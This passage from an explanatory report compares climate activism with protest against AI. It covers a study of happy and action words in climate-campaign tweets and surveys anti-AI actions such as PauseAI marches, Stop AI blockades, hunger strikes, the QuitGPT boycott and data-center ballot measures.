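Interviews can't show how many activists feel this way. Eklöf and her colleagues found former members through current ones, so they are unlikely to have reached people who left on bad terms with everyone. The interviewer also openly supported the cause, which may have made people more forthcoming but less inclined to criticize it. Still, both sets of interviews and the British surveys indicate that fear and activism can go together for a long time, provided that people have company and the work seems worthwhile.

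### Cheerful words and calls to act

Xu (2026), in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, analyzed 364,118 posts on Twitter (now X) from 19 occurrences of four annual climate campaigns, including Earth Day and Earth Hour. A computer program checked each post for words that express happiness and, separately, for words about taking action.

On average, the share of posts with happy words was 4.9 percentage points higher during an event than in the month before it, while the share with action words was 10.8 points lower. Happy words became more common relative to action words in 16 of the 19 cases. In a fuller statistical model, the estimated rise in happy words was 9 points, but that estimate is uncertain and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

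These figures measure the words people posted, which may not match their feelings or actions. Someone who posts "Happy Earth Day!" uses a happy word whatever her mood. Action words may have dropped simply because organizers ask people to sign up before an event and post photographs once it has begun. The measure of action is also less reliable than the measure of happiness. When two AI models independently classified a sample of posts, their agreement was 0.81 for happiness but only 0.34 for action, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

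Xu's distinction is still useful. A campaign can fill a social network with warm messages while making fewer requests for action. Measuring only the tone of the posts would miss this, so anyone who studies online campaigns about AI should count warm messages and requests for action separately.

### What people have done about AI

People have acted against AI in very different ways and for very different reasons.

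| Action | Target | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Street protests by PauseAI, since 2023 | Governments and AI companies | Extinction and loss of control, along with nearer harms |
| Blockades by Stop AI | OpenAI's offices in San Francisco | Extinction and loss of control |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The race to build superhuman AI |
| QuitGPT boycott, 2026 | OpenAI's income from subscriptions | A political donation, immigration enforcement and military work |
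| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | New data centers | Electricity bills, water use and the cost of living, with some fear for jobs |

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on building superhuman AI, and police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI. In September 2025 one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked the head of the company to say publicly that it would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did too, a demand that addresses the belief that no company can stop because the others won't.

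These actions are the clearest cases of people making sacrifices because they fear losing control of AI, but few people took part. Even a march through London's King's Cross district in February 2026, which PauseAI helped to organize, drew only hundreds, and the marchers' concerns ranged from worthless AI-generated content to human extinction.

QuitGPT drew far more support. It urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president had given money to a group supporting Donald Trump and because American immigration authorities were using a tool built on the company's technology. It grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. The organizers claimed more than a million participants, but they counted people who had only signed up or shared a post, so the number who canceled is unknown. Most of these objections are about who uses AI and whom OpenAI's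 leaders support, and few concern what AI might do on its own.

The ballot measures involved the most people. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and sided with the industry only once. As resistance to AI companies, the votes were far more effective than any hunger strike. But someone who votes against a data center because their electricity bill has risen may not fear AI, and would presumably vote against an aluminum smelter too. Someone who fears an AI takeover could vote the same way, and the results would not distinguish the two. The votes are therefore poor evidence that dread of AI leads to political action.

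### What is missing for AI campaigners

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI protesters as Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues surveyed XR, or followed them for a year as Thompson's team followed young environmentalists. Most of what is known about their feelings comes from people who chose to describe them. Trippenbach and his colleagues, for instance, say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. People who fear AI is becoming uncontrollable are more likely to want stricter regulation. This is the closest finding to a correlation between fear and action, but it concerns opinion rather than action.

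A comparison of the movements is therefore lopsided. XR spread to 79 countries within three years and had more than 160,000 addresses on its British mailing list. In April 2019, London's police arrested more than a thousand of its protesters in under two weeks, far more people than have usually attended a protest about AI. The median age in XR's survey was 63, and the Swedish interviewees were aged 21 to 67, but there seem to be no reliable figures on the age of AI protesters. XR and PauseAI both direct their demands at governments, but AI protesters often gather outside company offices, where a handful of executives make decisions about AI that no single oil company could make about the climate.

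A few threats and attacks have also involved fear of AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to prosecutors, he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. PauseAI and Stop AI say they reject violence. Two cases are too few to show how frightened people usually behave. The environmental movement has also had a violent fringe, such as the Earth Liberation Front in the 1990s.

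Little is documented about how AI groups look after frightened members. People who work on AI risk can share their grief at gatherings such as the Secular Solstice, but it is unclear whether AI protest groups have anything like XR's check-ins and grief circles. PauseAI does much of its organizing online, which makes it easy to join from a town where nobody else is worried. However, some of the Swedish activists became discouraged when their own group moved to video calls.
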